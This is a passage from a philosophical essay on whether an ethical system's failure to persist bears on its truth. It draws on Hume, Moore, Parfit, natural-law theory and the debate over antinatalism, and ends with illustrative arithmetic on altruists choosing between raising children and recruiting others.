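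The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, morality is the judgements, feelings and rules that people actually have, and scientists can try to explain it or predict its future. In the normative sense, it is how we ought to live. A forecast that an ethical system will fade is about morality in the empirical sense, while the claim that the system is mistaken is about morality in the normative sense. The comparison with astronomy assumes that there are moral truths, which some philosophers deny. But someone who thinks ethics is a matter of commitment can also keep a commitment that she expects other people to lose.

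### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The inference from "impartial ethics will die out" to "nobody ought to follow it" has the same gap. The premise that people ought to follow only rules that last could fill it, but is hard to defend. It may be right to share food equally during a siege, even if everyone will drop the rule when the siege ends.

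Hume also thought it a mistake to equate virtue with what is natural. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality, since both are rare.

G. E. Moore made a related objection to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". According to Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, Spencer held that ethics concerns the most evolved kind of conduct, peaceful cooperation. He considered people's altruistic tendencies weak and occasional but expected them to become strong and habitual with further evolution, which is nearly the opposite of Hardin's forecast.

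In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore replied that Spencer wrote as if he had shown that some conduct is better, when he had shown at most that it is more evolved. Natural selection favours whatever is fittest to survive, and if the Earth cooled, that might be a species we think far lower than ourselves. Moore acknowledged that Spencer's main argument was probably that more evolved conduct is better because it brings more pleasure. That argument involves no fallacy, but it makes pleasure the standard and evolution only a clue to it. Moore's objection applies whichever way evolution is heading, so Hardin's pessimism about altruism doesn't show that altruism is bad any more than Spencer's optimism shows that it is good.

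Neither Hume nor Moore made facts about persistence irrelevant. Moore accepted that the theory of evolution could help us find out what we can achieve and how. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong, in *Naturalizing Ethics*, point out that Hume ruled out only the step from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. Facts can still support a moral conclusion when combined with a premise about what matters, just as a doctor needs both knowledge of anatomy and the aim of curing the patient.

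The reason an ethics disappears can also be evidence about whether it was right. Suppose we think a certain ethics is as likely to be right as wrong, and that careful debate leads people to abandon 80 percent of wrong views but only 40 percent of right ones. If people abandon this ethics after such a debate, the chance that it is right falls from a half to a third:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

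But if the system disappears because its followers had fewer children, that would have happened whether or not it was right. The chance that it is right therefore stays at a half.

### What people are able to do

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though she may have a duty to call for help. Under this principle, a fact about people can count against a moral demand.

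Owen Flanagan proposed the principle of minimal psychological realism, which applies to whole moral theories. Under this principle, a moral theory should prescribe only character, decision-making and behaviour that "are possible, or are perceived to be possible, for creatures like us", as quoted in the First Things review *The Complexities of Morality*. The reviewer complains that this excludes almost nothing, because moral teachers don't usually admit that their ideal is impossible for everyone. Christianity may be an exception, since it teaches that people should be perfect and that nobody is.

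In their later chapter, Flanagan and his co-authors write that morality can't require behaviour that "no human beings have a propensity to seek". The norms most at risk of dying out easily pass this test, because some people follow them even though most may find them very hard. Tens of thousands of Catholic sisters live without children, and about a quarter of the respondents in Cappelen and colleagues' survey split the money equally every time.

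"Ought implies can" is also about what a person can do, whereas persistence is about populations over many generations. Every monk in a monastery may be able to keep his vows even if the monastery will close in a century. In the earlier example of selection against impartial concern, highly committed people became rarer, but it was still possible to follow the ethics.

The principle is a stronger objection to demands on a whole society. If no policy could make equal concern the norm in a country, its government has no duty to bring that about, though it may have a duty to fund foreign aid.

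J. L. Mackie wanted a stricter test. He called act utilitarianism, which requires everyone always to do whatever has the best results, "the ethics of fantasy", because most people would seldom live by it even if they accepted it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) answers that the force of this objection depends on what morality is. If people invent moral theories, as Mackie believed, it is plausible that a theory must not be unrealistically demanding. On several other views, we can hope but not assume that the best theory will be easy to live by.

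### Theories that defeat themselves

Derek Parfit also asked what follows if a theory is indirectly self-defeating, meaning that people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. His first target was the theory that each person should make their own life go as well as possible.

Imagine that your car breaks down in a desert at midnight. You offer the only other driver a reward for taking you home, but you can pay it only once you get there. You never knowingly do what is worse for you, and you can't lie convincingly. The driver sees that you won't pay once you are home, and leaves you in the desert. You would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would be better for you.

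Consequentialism, the view that everyone should make outcomes as good as possible, may have a similar problem. Much of people's happiness comes from strong particular desires, such as those involved in loving their families. If everyone became a "pure do-gooder", who always tries to improve the world as a whole, people might be much less happy. Parfit replies that consequentialism would then imply that people should not be pure do-gooders. Under consequentialism, people should have whatever motives have the best results, so the theory doesn't fail by its own standard.

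This reply also applies to an ethics that loses its followers. Suppose that utilitarians who give away most of their income have no children, and that the world is worse in the long run because there are fewer utilitarians. Those later effects also matter under utilitarianism, so by their own theory, without any change to it, some of these utilitarians should give less and raise families.

An ethics of fixed rules can't adjust in this way. An order might be founded to provide nurses for the sick in every century, but have a rule that forbids members to have children or recruit anyone. If the members obey it perfectly, there will be no nurses after them, so their own aim gives them a reason to change the rule.

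Parfit considers a more extreme possibility, in which a theory is "self-effacing", meaning it implies that people should stop believing it. He argues that being self-effacing wouldn't show a theory to be false. In his example, Satan makes belief in the best moral theory, whichever it is, have bad effects by that theory's own standards. We might be better off not believing the theory, but Satan's interference would be no evidence against it. Similarly, selection through family size can remove a theory's believers without bearing on whether they are right.

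Parfit allows that the answer may be different if morality is a social product. John Rawls held that people must be able to accept their principles openly and acknowledge them to each other, and a self-effacing theory would fail that condition. But Parfit doubts that consequentialism would ever require everyone to forget it. Even if most people did better with another morality, a few should keep believing in consequentialism in case the other morality became disastrous, and the theory would need to survive only in that small minority.

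*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) objects that choosing one's motives may be no easier than choosing one's actions. Whatever stops people from achieving a theory's aims directly may also stop them from acquiring the motives it recommends. For example, a couple who have children only to supply the world with altruists might be cold parents, and their children might reject altruism as a result. This is a practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that the couple's ethics is false.

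Ordinary partiality can defeat itself more directly. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), Parfit argued that when a theory gives different people different aims, everyone can follow it and still achieve those aims less well than if no one had. Suppose two parents can each give either 10 units of benefit to their own child or 15 to the other's. Whatever the other parent does, each helps their own child more by choosing the 10. If both do this, each child gets 10 when each could have had 15. An impartial theory avoids this problem because it gives both parents the same aim. An ethics that fits human nature well can therefore have a logical problem that a more demanding one lacks.

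### Natural law

Some philosophers think that what makes a norm right is partly its fit with human nature. Natural-law theories hold that reason can discover objective moral rules by studying nature. *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law* (Faria and Campos, 2021) describes a Darwinian version defended by Larry Arnhart and others. On this view, moral rules are right if they help people satisfy inclinations all humans share, such as staying alive, having children, living with others and gaining knowledge. If an ethical system died out because it frustrated these inclinations, that would be a sign that it had been wrong.

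Faria and Campos reject this version because it assumes a fixed human nature, an assumption Hull also criticized. They propose that the right rules are those that help groups survive and reproduce, and that these rules can vary with circumstances and still be objective. People whose rules lead their group to extinction may therefore be following false rules, which links dying out to being mistaken more closely than most theories do.

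Faria and Campos have to answer the philosopher Sharon Street, who argues that evolution gave people moral tendencies because they helped their ancestors reproduce, and that we don't need moral truths to explain them. They reply that the mind also has an open-ended ability to find new rules, much as the immune system can produce new antibodies, and that moral change has been too fast for fixed instincts to explain. This is good evidence that people can discover which rules help a group survive. It shows that they are discovering what is right only if the right rules are the ones that help a group survive, which Street denies.

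Their view also has implausible results. They cite the Nuer's wars of expansion against the Dinka, but it is hard to believe that losing these wars was evidence against the Dinka's morality. The verdict on an ethical system can also depend on the period one chooses. Small-family norms have spread for a century and might retreat over the next ten generations, but it would be strange if that alone made them right in one period and wrong in the other.

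Older natural-law thinkers believed a person could live well without having many descendants. Thomas Aquinas defended celibacy by arguing that the duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole. Some people can devote themselves to contemplation as long as enough others have families, just as some soldiers carry the standard while others fight. Philippa Foot, who revived Aristotle's idea that what is good for a living thing depends on its kind, wrote in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that choosing to be childless need not be a defect in a human being, because important work, for example, can be a reason to give up family life. Both could accept a celibate minority that always depends on recruits, but Aquinas's argument wouldn't support celibacy for everyone.

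### Antinatalism

Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, is the clearest test of whether an ethical system has to last. Its best-known defender, David Benatar, relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure, which LoSapio (2024) sets out as follows.

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

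According to Benatar, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has no disadvantage, while existing always involves some pain. Critics can reject the asymmetry, for example by arguing that if the absence of pain can be good when nobody benefits, the absence of pleasure might be bad when nobody is deprived.

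If everyone accepted antinatalism and acted on it, humanity would die out within about a century, and antinatalism with it. Matti Häyry's *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) says that those who oppose all births have to justify eventual extinction, because their view inevitably leads to it. Antinatalists don't regard this as a refutation. They think an ethics that disappears once births end has succeeded, much as a campaign against smallpox can close once the disease is gone.

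Antinatalists are much more likely to disappear while other people go on having children. Brian Tomasik, who supports the movement, writes on his website Reducing Suffering that even if 99 percent of people were convinced, the other 1 percent would pass on their genes and worldview. Suppose that 80 million people out of 8 billion kept having children, and that each generation was 50 percent larger than the one before. The population would return to 8 billion in less than twelve generations, or about three hundred years. Antinatalism would have failed to end births but would have prevented billions of them, which someone who thinks each birth is a harm would count as a benefit.

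Häyry and Sukenick have proposed a new argument for antinatalism, that societies which favour having children impose a way of life on people who never chose it. When they shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who identified as an evolutionary psychologist called all such arguments "futile" on an evolutionary timescale. The commenter expects later generations to resist antinatalism even more strongly, much as Charles Galton Darwin expected them to resist appeals for small families.

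This prediction is sensible and would matter to anyone deciding whether to campaign for antinatalism. But it weakens the commenter's other point, that most people already find the view absurd. If selection makes people reject antinatalism whether or not it is true, their rejection is poor evidence that it is false. Benatar's critics do better to argue against the asymmetry or to point out, as the commenter does, that most people say they are happy.

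Whether antinatalists should respond to the prediction by having children depends on why they oppose birth. Someone who believes that having a child wrongs that child can't consistently have one for the sake of the movement, but someone who wants fewer births or less suffering overall might have a reason to. Tomasik suggests that antinatalists' children would probably care about suffering more than average, because of both genes and upbringing, so antinatalists who had children might reduce births in the long run. He thinks this probably doesn't outweigh the time and money that active campaigners would lose, and he still believes that bringing people into lives that may contain extreme suffering harms them.

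In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Vinding (2021) likewise warns against assuming that the best way to reduce suffering is to persuade people not to have children. He compares this to arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts, and then claiming that it is also the best way to improve human welfare.

### Altruists who want successors

An altruist who wants to help people in every century has a stronger reason than an antinatalist to care whether her ethics survives, because if altruism disappears, strangers in later centuries will lose the help altruists would have given them. She therefore has reason to think about children, teaching and recruitment, even if she doesn't share Hanson's preference for values that help people leave descendants.

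Suppose she expects to give $200,000 to charity during her life, and raising a child would reduce this by $100,000. If the child has a 40 percent chance of growing up to give $200,000, the expected gain is $80,000, slightly less than the donations she gives up. With a 60 percent chance, the expected gain is $120,000, which is more than she gives up. But if she could win a lasting recruit for $20,000, the same $100,000 would bring in five, who would give $1 million between them. Recruitment looks cheap here because other parents have paid to raise the recruits. These figures are invented, and they leave out the value of the child's own life, which a utilitarian would also count.

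She would also have to decide how much to ask of other people. If she taught a hundred students to give away half their income and five did so for life, they would give a total of two and a half incomes a year. If she asked for a tenth and forty complied, they would give four. She might therefore teach the easier rule, even if she believed the harder one was right and followed it herself.
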